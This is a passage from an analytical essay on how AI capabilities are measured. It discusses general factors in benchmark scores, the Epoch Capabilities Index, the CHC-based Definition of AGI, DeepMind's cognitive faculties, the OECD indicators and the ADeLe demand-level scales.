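Much of the disagreement over whether there are one, two or three factors is about how to describe similar data rather than about the language models themselves. In every row, the scores largely rise and fall together, with some smaller pattern on top. The shares differ partly because Krakauer used only five tests and Burnham many more.

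### A scale that assumes one dimension

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and real tables of AI scores are mostly empty. Developers stop running old tests once every new model gets nearly full marks, and nobody can run the newest tests on a model that is no longer available. A simple average doesn't help when models took different tests because, as *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) points out, it ignores how difficult the questions were.

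Item response theory deals with both problems by estimating a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. In its one-dimensional form, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. We can compare two test-takers who answered different questions as long as other test-takers' answers link those questions.

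The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so they had less than a fifth of the possible scores. On their scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would be expected to score 23% and GPT-5 88%. On one with a difficulty of 4, both would score close to zero, and we would learn almost nothing about which was better. (The published index uses the same method with larger numbers.)

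Principal component analysis can show that one dimension isn't enough, but Ho and colleagues' method assumes a single dimension from the start. They say that the assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. To see how much error this causes, they compare the predicted scores with the real ones. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions account for 71% of the variance on average. The errors have a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better.

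They also compared the index with the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length isn't one of the index's inputs. The index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the length, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. This supports a general score, but less strongly than it appears to, because both measures rise with a model's release date and almost any two things that rise together will correlate.

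Some features of the scale come from the method, not the models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence on the index. Equal steps on the index also may not represent equal gains in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The index can rank models, but whether one model's lead is twice as large as another's depends on the shape of the curve that Epoch AI chose.

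### Bigger and newer models

Language models, unlike people, come in versions, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose two models from 2023 score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on two tests, and two from 2025 score (80, 90) and (90, 80). Within each year, the model that is better on one test is worse on the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.95, and the first component accounts for 97% of the variance.

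Epoch AI warns that its own correlations may partly reflect how new the models are, since some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. To remove this effect, Krakauer took 19 models with scores on five tests, fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time, and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Models that score above the trend on one test therefore usually do so on the others, so newness doesn't explain the whole general factor.

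Size could explain much of the rest, because developers release small and large models at the same time. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Human testing has no equivalent of this problem. Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with their comprehension factor and at about 0.5 with their other two factors. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general ability, with diminishing returns.

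Kearns proposes a formula in which a model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce its scores. He reports that this formula fits scores on Open LLM Leaderboard tasks better than ordinary factor analysis does, and that the dominant factor no longer appears. It is also better than methods that ignore measurement error at predicting scores on tests left out of the fit.

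If making a model larger improves nearly everything it does, then size is a cause of the general factor, and a better candidate for a cause than anything psychologists have found in people. We still don't know how size produces this effect. A larger model might have more of a single ability that all the tests need, or it might have room for thousands of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. In the second case, Thomson's explanation would fit language models very well.

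Burnham similarly distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so any real progress improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each in turn because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

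I think the two worlds are ends of a range, and we can't tell from the correlations where we are on it. Developers could investigate this by training a model heavily on one kind of task and seeing which other scores rise. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that nobody prepared them for, though he notes that it's hard to know what counts as unusual without seeing the training data.

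### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that it is. He divided the history of language models into periods and analyzed each separately, using four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
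| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

In his interpretation, all developers took the same approach in 2023, using larger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. From 2024 they began to specialize. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, moved ahead on some kinds of task but not others.

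The last figure rests on four models, which is too few to support any conclusion, and Krakauer says he can't test it. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous period, one shuffled table in twenty had a first component of 64% or more. Chance correlations are even larger with four models. The average squared correlation between two unrelated columns of n scores is 1/(n − 1), or a third when n is 4, so four unrelated tests would give a first component of between 50% and 71% on average. A share of 64% is therefore about what we would see if there were no general factor, though it is also compatible with a fairly strong one.

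The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has slightly more support. When Krakauer added a test of graduate-level science, the share still fell, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. He interprets this as a real divergence between models. His test for a change in early 2024 gives a p-value of 0.004, but as he points out, it compares sets of models that overlap almost completely. The share could also have fallen because the best models approached full marks on the tests. The remaining differences between them would then be mostly noise, which lowers correlations. This may have happened at the same time as the models diverged. His data end in December 2025, so they can't show whether the trend continued.

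Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But most of this negative correlation is an arithmetic result of removing the component. The five tests have almost equal weights in it, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25, whatever the models' abilities.

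The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs hint at a second dimension that separates hard reasoning from routine step-by-step work, but no second component passed the shuffling test in any of his seven analyses.

### Abilities that leave no trace

The ADeLe team objects to using factor analysis to find dimensions, and prefers to define them in advance from what tasks demand. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so an ability that every model in a sample has, or that every model lacks, cannot appear as a factor.

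Factor analysis can't detect an ability on which all the models score the same. Suppose all the models read English fluently and forget each conversation once it ends. They all score 100 on a reading test and 0 on a test of long-term memory. Both tests have a standard deviation of zero, so their correlations with the other tests are undefined and they drop out of the analysis. Yet every other test in the table requires reading, and the lack of memory could be the main reason the models can't do a particular job. If one developer adds long-term memory that works, a new dimension may appear even though the older models haven't changed.

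Factor analysis in people also will not find a factor for abilities that every healthy adult has to the same degree. But the human population hardly changes from one decade to the next, so psychologists can find its dimensions once and keep using them. AI developers, in contrast, replace most of their models every year or two. The ADeLe Team makes the same complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale can shift when the models or benchmarks in its table change.

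They also object to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover the range of human abilities, whereas AI researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are available. Burnham's analysis, they say, relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics. Burnell and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. HELM's designers meant its tasks to cover many abilities, but the results could mean either that language models have only three abilities or that the tasks measure only three.

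The ADeLe Team attribute the conflicting counts of one, two and three factors to changing models and narrow tests. I think they overlook the choice of method, since the three-factor data would also have given a large first component. But they are right that the number of factors depends on the particular set of models and tests, so we can't take it as the number of abilities that AI systems have.

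### One factor can go with a jagged profile

The ADeLe Team go further and call it "inconsistent" to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and also that their abilities are jagged. This doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Three models and a person take a test of mathematics and a test of memory:

| | Mathematics | Memory | Lead over the person in mathematics | Lead over the person in memory |
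|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 70 | 10 | +20 | −50 |
| Middle model | 80 | 20 | +30 | −40 |
| Newest model | 90 | 30 | +40 | −30 |
| Person | 50 | 60 | | |

Among the models, scores on the mathematics and memory tests correlate perfectly, so a single general factor accounts for 100% of the variance. But every model is far ahead of the person in mathematics and far behind in memory. Relative to the person, the oldest model is 70 points stronger in mathematics than in memory, and so is the newest. Steady progress along the general factor has therefore not made the models less jagged.

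The reason is that the method first subtracts each test's average score. This removes whatever all the models have in common, including that they are all much better at mathematics than at memory. Jaggedness usually refers to how models' abilities compare with people's, and the analysis includes no human scores.

Two components can also be necessary to describe models' scores when the models aren't jagged. Four models that score (50, 62), (52, 60), (50, 58) and (48, 60) have no correlation between the tests, so describing their scores takes two equal components. But each model scores within two points of the person on both tests.

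The ADeLe Team would have a better case if "jagged" meant that each model has its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A single strong factor does limit that kind of unevenness, because it implies that models are mostly strong and weak in the same areas. The evidence suggests this is roughly true of language models, with exceptions such as Claude's strength in programming.

In the example, one number is enough to rank the three models because each scores higher than the ones before it on every ability. Ranking the person alongside them would still require weights for mathematics and memory, and the perfect correlation across the models doesn't help choose those weights.

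## Which dimensions do theories of human cognition supply?

Several groups have taken their dimensions from psychology instead of from AI test scores, because psychologists have tested people for more than a century and people change far more slowly than language models do. Three of the resulting frameworks have nine or ten dimensions each, but they divide cognition so differently that the same model's abilities can look even in one and very uneven in another.

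### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the leading model of human cognitive abilities, arranges them in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples), associative memory (linking unrelated things, such as a name and a face) and spatial scanning (finding a path through a maze). Narrow abilities that correlate strongly with each other form a broad ability in the middle layer, such as reasoning or visual processing. The broad abilities correlate with each other less strongly, and the top layer is the general factor, g.

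The theory merges two older ones. Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated the reasoning people use on unfamiliar problems from the knowledge they have acquired, and later added more broad abilities. John Carroll derived the three layers by reanalyzing more than 400 sets of test scores for a 1993 book. Horn never accepted the general factor at the top, and psychologists still argue about it.

For AI researchers, the main attraction of CHC is that it comes with tests. According to *A Definition of AGI*, publishers had revised almost all major individually administered intelligence tests along CHC lines by the 2000s. To test whether a model has a particular narrow ability, researchers can start from questions that psychologists wrote to isolate it in people.

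But CHC comes from factor analysis, which misses any ability that all healthy adults share, such as recognizing a cup from an odd angle or noticing that someone has walked into the room. A machine may well lack such an ability, and that gap would matter a great deal.

### Ten domains worth ten points each

The framework closest to CHC is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025. One co-author, Kevin McGrew, helped develop CHC. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains from CHC's broad abilities and gives each 10% of the total score, so a system can't score highly without doing well in many of them.

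Each domain has parts with their own points. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. These are the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
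| Reading and writing | from recognizing letters to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
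| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people mostly learn at school and which fill the models' training data, but only 28 of the other 70. Its total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and 12 of those points come from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve images. Hendrycks's team recorded GPT-4 as unable to see or hear, so a good part of the gain comes from adding these senses.

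The most striking result is that neither model earned a point for long-term memory storage, whether for linking new facts, remembering the gist of a story or recalling something word for word. People find the questions easy, such as what happened at the end of a novel draft they read yesterday, or the name of someone they met the day before. The gap remained in 2026. That February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described models as "kind of frozen" once developers release them, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

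Both models also got none of the four points for avoiding made-up answers. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign. The correct answer is that he never fought there.

Developers can work around both weaknesses by putting a whole project's files into the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) or by letting it look facts up with a search tool. *A Definition of AGI* calls these methods "capability contortions" and gives no credit for them as memory. Long contexts are expensive and can't hold weeks of accumulated experience, and a search tool won't help a model remember a private conversation. The objection is sound for an assistant that has to work with someone for months, but a user may never notice the missing memory in a task that fits in the context window.

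Hendrycks's team says that 100% stands for someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. They did not set the scale by testing a sample of people, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean "57% of a person". The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. A typical graduate would probably score well below 100%, so the gap between GPT-5 and a typical graduate is smaller than 43 points, by an unknown amount.

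Graders also score models by hand. The framework specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time and developers can't simply train on the answers. This also means two graders may give the same model different totals. As of August 2026, *A Definition of AGI*'s website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there was no official 2026 score for comparison.

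### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Ryan Burnell, who led the 2023 study that found three factors in language model scores, published a framework with colleagues at Google DeepMind in March 2026. They argue that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks framework, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

Their list has eight basic faculties:

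- **Perception:** taking in sights, sounds and text
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** keeping information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking

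Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

Burnell's team drew on more than test scores, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Patient studies can reveal abilities that factor analysis misses. If a brain injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two are separate, even if every healthy person has both. The team cites evidence that people can lose higher-level visual processing while keeping the low-level kind, or the reverse. The team still had to judge which abilities deserve their own heading, and it presents the list as a starting point.

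The measurement plan is stricter than anything in the Hendrycks framework. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, some easy for people and some at the limit of human ability. The tasks must stay secret so that models can't train on them, and an independent third party must check both the tasks and the results. Adults with at least an upper secondary education then do the same tasks, and a system's score on a faculty is its percentile among them.

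Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty taken separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten. If people's scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, near the top of the usual range for human tests, the chance that a random person is above the median on all n faculties is exactly 1/(n + 1), or one in eleven for ten faculties. With no correlation, it would be one in 1,024. A system could therefore fall below the median on some faculties and still do better overall than most people in the sample.

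No real system has a place on this scale yet. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell's team found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks for other faculties are public, so the answers may be in models' training data.

To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Between March 17 and April 16, 2026, entrants could submit tests for those four faculties or for executive functions and compete for $200,000 in prizes. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by an entrant who submitted a test of executive functions, describes the contest's premise that existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem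 or matched it to something in its training data.

There is little evidence about the quality of the tests the contest produced. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, published by nocode.tech, reports that the results came out on June 1 and that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that an AI system had written another winning entry, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't examine that entry. Even excellent entries would need secret questions, an outside audit and a human sample before anyone could use them for the profiles.

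Google DeepMind's next benchmark on Kaggle had a different purpose, to test the reliability of language models. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the set of 544 prompts in November. A model has to answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

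None of the three frameworks has a heading for this sort of reliability. Burnell's team mentions that a model can give wildly different results on repeated attempts, but treats this as noise that makes a score less certain. That is usually good enough for people. An adult who can answer an easy question today can answer it tomorrow, so psychologists had little reason to make reliability a broad ability. But a model may get the same question right only nine times out of ten, and a company that wants it to handle refunds will care about the one failure.

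### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that advises mostly wealthy countries on economic and social policy, released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. It wanted to compare AI with the full range of abilities that people use at work, so the list includes physical skills. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that more than 50 experts in computer science, psychology and related fields contributed over five years.

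Each of the nine scales has five levels, from very basic functions at level 1 to full human capacity at level 5. The experts assigned the following ratings after reviewing benchmarks, research and example systems:

| Scale | Rating, June 2025 | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | about 3 | the most advanced language models, such as ChatGPT's |
| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT 4o; AIBO, a social robot made by Sony |
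| Problem solving | 2 | planning and logic programs (language models are partly at 3, partly at 1) |
| Creativity | 3 | foundation models, image generators, AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | language models and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | a sample of 120 computer vision applications |
| Manipulation | 2 | robot arms in factories |
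| Robotic intelligence | about 2 | delivery robots, industrial automation |

The table combines ratings of different kinds of systems. The language rating comes from language models, the manipulation rating from robot arms, and the problem-solving rating from planning programs that can't hold a conversation. The table therefore describes the state of the technology in several separate fields, and no existing system matches the whole profile.

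Each OECD scale also combines several things. The social interaction scale covers seven dimensions, including having a body, remembering past encounters and reading social cues. ChatGPT 4o and AIBO are both at level 2, although ChatGPT 4o had a strong social memory but no body, and AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems. The two-axis grid in Levels of AGI had the same problem, but in the OECD scales it occurs within a single dimension.

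The human standard for level 5 also varies between scales. In vision, level 5 is ordinary human sight. In creativity, the general population is at level 4, and level 5 requires work comparable to that of world-class creators, such as an international bestseller. In social interaction, level 5 requires an "unlimited, adaptive social memory", which no person has. A rating of 3 is therefore a different distance from an ordinary adult in vision than in creativity.

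The metacognition scale has stronger support. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen rated how much metacognition test questions demand and then looked at how well language models performed at each level, an approach that the ADeLe project applies to many abilities. Their examples show why it's hard to isolate one ability. At level 1, a robot has to estimate how long it needs to cook a soup for lactose-intolerant guests, and then cook it. At level 5, an assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar and email it to a colleague. The email task needs more judgment about what the assistant knows and can do, but a chatbot with access to files and email would have a far better chance at it than at the soup.

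The OECD has since expanded its method. The *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) summarizes a methods volume that lists ten indicators. The tenth is consciousness, which the OECD describes as a draft and left out of the beta release. The ratings in the table still cover GPT-4, ChatGPT 4o and robots from the same period, so they reflect AI capabilities no later than mid-2025.

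### Where the lists disagree

The frameworks agree on a core of language, reasoning or problem solving, memory and vision. They disagree about much of the rest:

| Ability | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | no domain; part of reasoning and working memory | a basic faculty | no scale |
| Social cognition | spread over several domains | a composite faculty | a scale that includes having a body |
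| Speed | a domain | left out, but measured alongside | no scale; time limits count in manipulation |
| Movement | left out | one part of generation | two scales |
| Memory and learning | three domains | two faculties | one scale, shared with knowledge |
| Metacognition | no domain | a basic faculty | a scale, shared with critical thinking |
| Creativity | fluency of ideas, under retrieval | no faculty; partly under executive functions | a scale |

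A weakness in attention, for example, can go unrecorded if a framework doesn't score attention separately. Suppose a model loses track of its instructions whenever a document contains enough irrelevant detail. On the DeepMind list, this would lower the model's score for an entire faculty. In the Hendrycks framework, it would lower the score only if the distraction spoiled a test of something else, such as reading. A tester who used short questions without irrelevant detail might never see the problem.

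A model with very poor social skills would get very different results in the three frameworks. Hendrycks's team gives two points out of 100 to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. They place empathy under common sense and the recognition of facial emotions under image captioning. Even if the model lost every point for theory of mind, common sense and visual perception, it could still score 92%. Burnell's team would give it a very low percentile on one of ten faculties and expect it to fail at some jobs that most people can do. On the OECD's scale, it would be near the bottom. A chatbot with good social skills would be there too, at least compared with people, because the upper levels require a body.

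The frameworks seem to contradict each other on whether AI has theory of mind. The OECD experts wrote in June 2025 that AI "lacks theory of mind". Four months later, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-4 a zero for it and GPT-5 full marks. Better models are part of the explanation, but the tests also differ. One question in *A Definition of AGI* describes a sealed can of moldy chips and asks whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know about the mold. The OECD scale covers skills such as catching a waiter's attention or judging when to interrupt a group, which a model can easily lack even if it answers the written question correctly.

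Burnell's team accepts that quick thinking is partly cognitive, since it depends on choosing a good strategy, but a system's response time also depends on its chips and network connection. If speed is a domain of intelligence, moving a model to faster hardware makes it more intelligent. The Hendrycks framework includes speed as a domain, and GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 there, partly because it often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. That mode is meant to improve answers, so it can raise a model's reasoning score while lowering its speed score. Penalizing slow responses is reasonable for a self-driving car, but the delay hardly matters to someone who wants a proof checked by tomorrow.

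The treatment of movement matters most for chatbots, because they have no bodies. Two of the OECD's nine scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover movement, and a language model on its own can't register on either. Hendrycks's team excludes movement because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. Burnell's team puts motor control in the same faculty as writing and speaking, so how much the lack of a body would lower a model's score would depend on how they combine the tasks within that faculty.

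Memory shows how much a model's profile can depend on how a framework divides abilities. In the Hendrycks framework, GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge, 4 for retrieval and 0 for storage. The OECD puts all three on one scale and rates language models at 3 out of 5, a middling score that hides the zero. But the lack of ongoing learning also limits models' ratings on other OECD scales, because the top levels for language, problem solving, vision and robotics all require a system to keep learning or adapting from experience. In the Hendrycks framework, the same defect lowers the total by ten points, mostly on one dimension.

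We can estimate the effect of such choices by regrouping the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, with each group still counting equally:

| Grouping | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Speed replaced by movement, with a score of zero | 24% | 54% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged into one domain | 19% | 47% |
| The three memory domains merged into one | 29% | 65% |

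Both mergers are defensible. Cattell already treated acquired knowledge as one broad ability, and Burnell's team prefers not to divide memory into short-term and long-term kinds, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not share. GPT-5 gains 8 points from one merger and loses 10 from the other without answering a single question differently. It stays far ahead of GPT-4 in every row, as it must, since it is at least as good in all ten domains. So the framework is much better evidence that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 than that it was 57% of the way to anything. (Hendrycks's team also warns that the total can mislead, and other formulas for combining the domains give very different totals.)

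The frameworks also differ in what they test. Burnell's team wants to test the whole system, including its built-in tools and its harness (the software that manages the model's context, tools and attempts). They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes a person smarter, and that a history test measures searching instead of memory if the system can look up the answers. Their remedy is to give people the same tools. With a harness that saves notes between sessions, a model might do well on the DeepMind memory tests, and Hendrycks's team might still call its memory a contortion. Both ways of testing are useful, because a customer buys the system with its notes, while a researcher who wants to know what the next model needs would want the score without them.

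### Should people be the yardstick?

All three frameworks start from human abilities, so they reward what our species happens to be good at, a weakness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel see in any human standard. They also have no natural place for abilities that humans lack. Burnell and colleagues mention two that AI systems already have, perceiving the world by LiDAR (measuring distances with laser light) and generating images directly. They expect systems to develop others that won't fit their list.

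Burnell's team made one exception, adding "text perception" because a language model receives text directly as a string of symbols, whereas people take it in only through their eyes, ears or fingertips. They proposed that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. This is a sensible fix, but it measures the new ability by its nearest human equivalent. A model that reads a thousand pages in a minute gets no credit for its speed, because they leave speed out of the faculties.

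Tests designed for people can also be too easy to show differences between AI models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for holding text in working memory, because the tests use short lists of digits or words, which are hard enough for people. But GPT-5 can keep track of much longer documents. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges this and notes that the improvement shows up under reading comprehension instead. The OECD's scales can similarly hide superhuman performance. Its experts describe some planning programs as superhuman at logistics but put them at level 2 for problem solving, because someone must first state the problem in a formal language.

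As with IQ tests, a good score may not mean the same thing in a machine as in a person, since a model may have seen thousands of similar questions. Hendrycks's team recommends rephrasing the questions to check for this, and Burnell's team wants to keep them secret. These precautions make it harder for a model to score well just because it has seen similar questions, but they don't guarantee that a "working memory" test measures a single ability in a language model.

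One reason to use human dimensions is that most readers care about how AI compares with people. The OECD argues that benchmark results mean little to non-experts without a human comparison, and that even AI researchers can't tell how the results relate to real tasks. Employers designed most jobs around human abilities, so a government that wants to know whose work may change needs to compare AI with those abilities. It would learn little from a profile that used dimensions invented for machines.

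The OECD (2026) has tried to put this into practice with an index of how far current AI falls short of the capabilities each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that call for understanding other people, judgment in context and responsibility. Some occupations are more exposed to language systems and others to robots, which a single score for AI could not have shown. But the index depends on its nine underlying scales, so if the levels for social interaction are too demanding, jobs that involve people will look safer than they are.

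Researchers don't yet know whether human dimensions predict performance at work. Burnell's team has good theoretical reasons to expect, for instance, that a system that plans badly will struggle with long tasks, but says such links still have to be demonstrated. Hendrycks's team says that its score does not directly predict automation. The argument from policy therefore supports the OECD's project better than it supports the other two, and even there it depends on a link that nobody has tested much.

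A profile based on human abilities can be irrelevant to questions about danger. *A Definition of AGI* itself lists kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic and one that could run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Such a system might still have no long-term memory and no sense of rhythm, so a regulator who waited for it to match humans on every ability would be tracking the wrong measures. The profile is more useful to an employer deciding whether to give an AI a receptionist's job, who would want to know about its memory first.

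## Can dimensions be defined by what tasks demand?

Dimensions drawn from test scores depend on which models took the tests, and those drawn from psychology suit people better than machines. A third approach defines dimensions by what tasks demand. Someone reads a question and judges how much logic, medical knowledge or attention it takes to answer. That judgment doesn't change when new models come out, and it can cover an ability that every current model lacks.

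ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", defines capability dimensions by what tasks demand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026. A demand level is how much of a given capability a task requires, on a fixed scale. ADeLe places models' abilities on the same scales, so anyone can compare a model's abilities with a question's demands.

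### Rating a question

ADeLe has 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming new concepts; picking out relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modeling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | everyday life; formal sciences such as mathematics; natural sciences; applied sciences such as medicine and law; social sciences and humanities |
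| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks; volume, or how long a competent person would need |

The last two scales cover things that make a question easy or hard but are unrelated to ability. A model may remember a common question, and ten easy additions are harder to get all right than one, although they need no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

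Experts chose the list of abilities, as they did for the human frameworks, and adapted most of them from an earlier taxonomy based on human psychology, animal research and AI. They left out hearing, and they consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about machines.

Each scale has a rubric that describes the ability and then every level from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. These are the levels for quantitative reasoning, illustrated with questions that Zhou and colleagues discuss:

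| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Where will Sally look? |
| 1 | a simple question about a population |
| 2 | a medical question about a 58-year-old man |
| 3 | find the distance between the centers of two triangles, one of which has a corner reflected across a side |
| 4 | most of the olympiad problems in a benchmark called RIMO-N |
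| 5 | decide whether a polynomial exists whose values, for positive whole numbers, include every positive number that isn't a perfect square and no perfect squares |

The levels are meant to be absolute. According to Zhou and colleagues, a question is at level *l* if a random sample of 10^*l* people would have more than a 95% chance of including at least one who gets it right. That requires about 26% of people to get a level 1 question right, 3% for level 2 and 0.3% for level 3.

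The ratings don't always fit this definition, because they come from a reader applying the rubric, not from a sample of people. For example, one question asks for the new length of a 4 cm by 6 cm picture after it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm. The raters put its demand for formal-science knowledge at level 2, which implies that about 3% of people could answer it, but far more could. The preprint also suggests that the marble question might be at level 4 for modeling other minds, which would put it beyond all but about 3 people in 10,000, yet most children get it right by the age of five. The levels put questions in a sensible order, but when a model has an ability of 4, that ability is not necessarily as rare among people as the definition implies.

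### Can a language model do the rating?

The reader is usually GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, a total of 289,944 ratings. Having people do this would have cost too much. A third of the questions come from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, according to the counts on the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

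To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on consensus ratings. Researchers measured agreement on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five people averaged 0.83 with each other, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus. DeepSeek-V3, from a different company, scored 0.83, and a much smaller Llama model scored 0.74. GPT-4o also gave almost the same ratings after the researchers shuffled the answer options.

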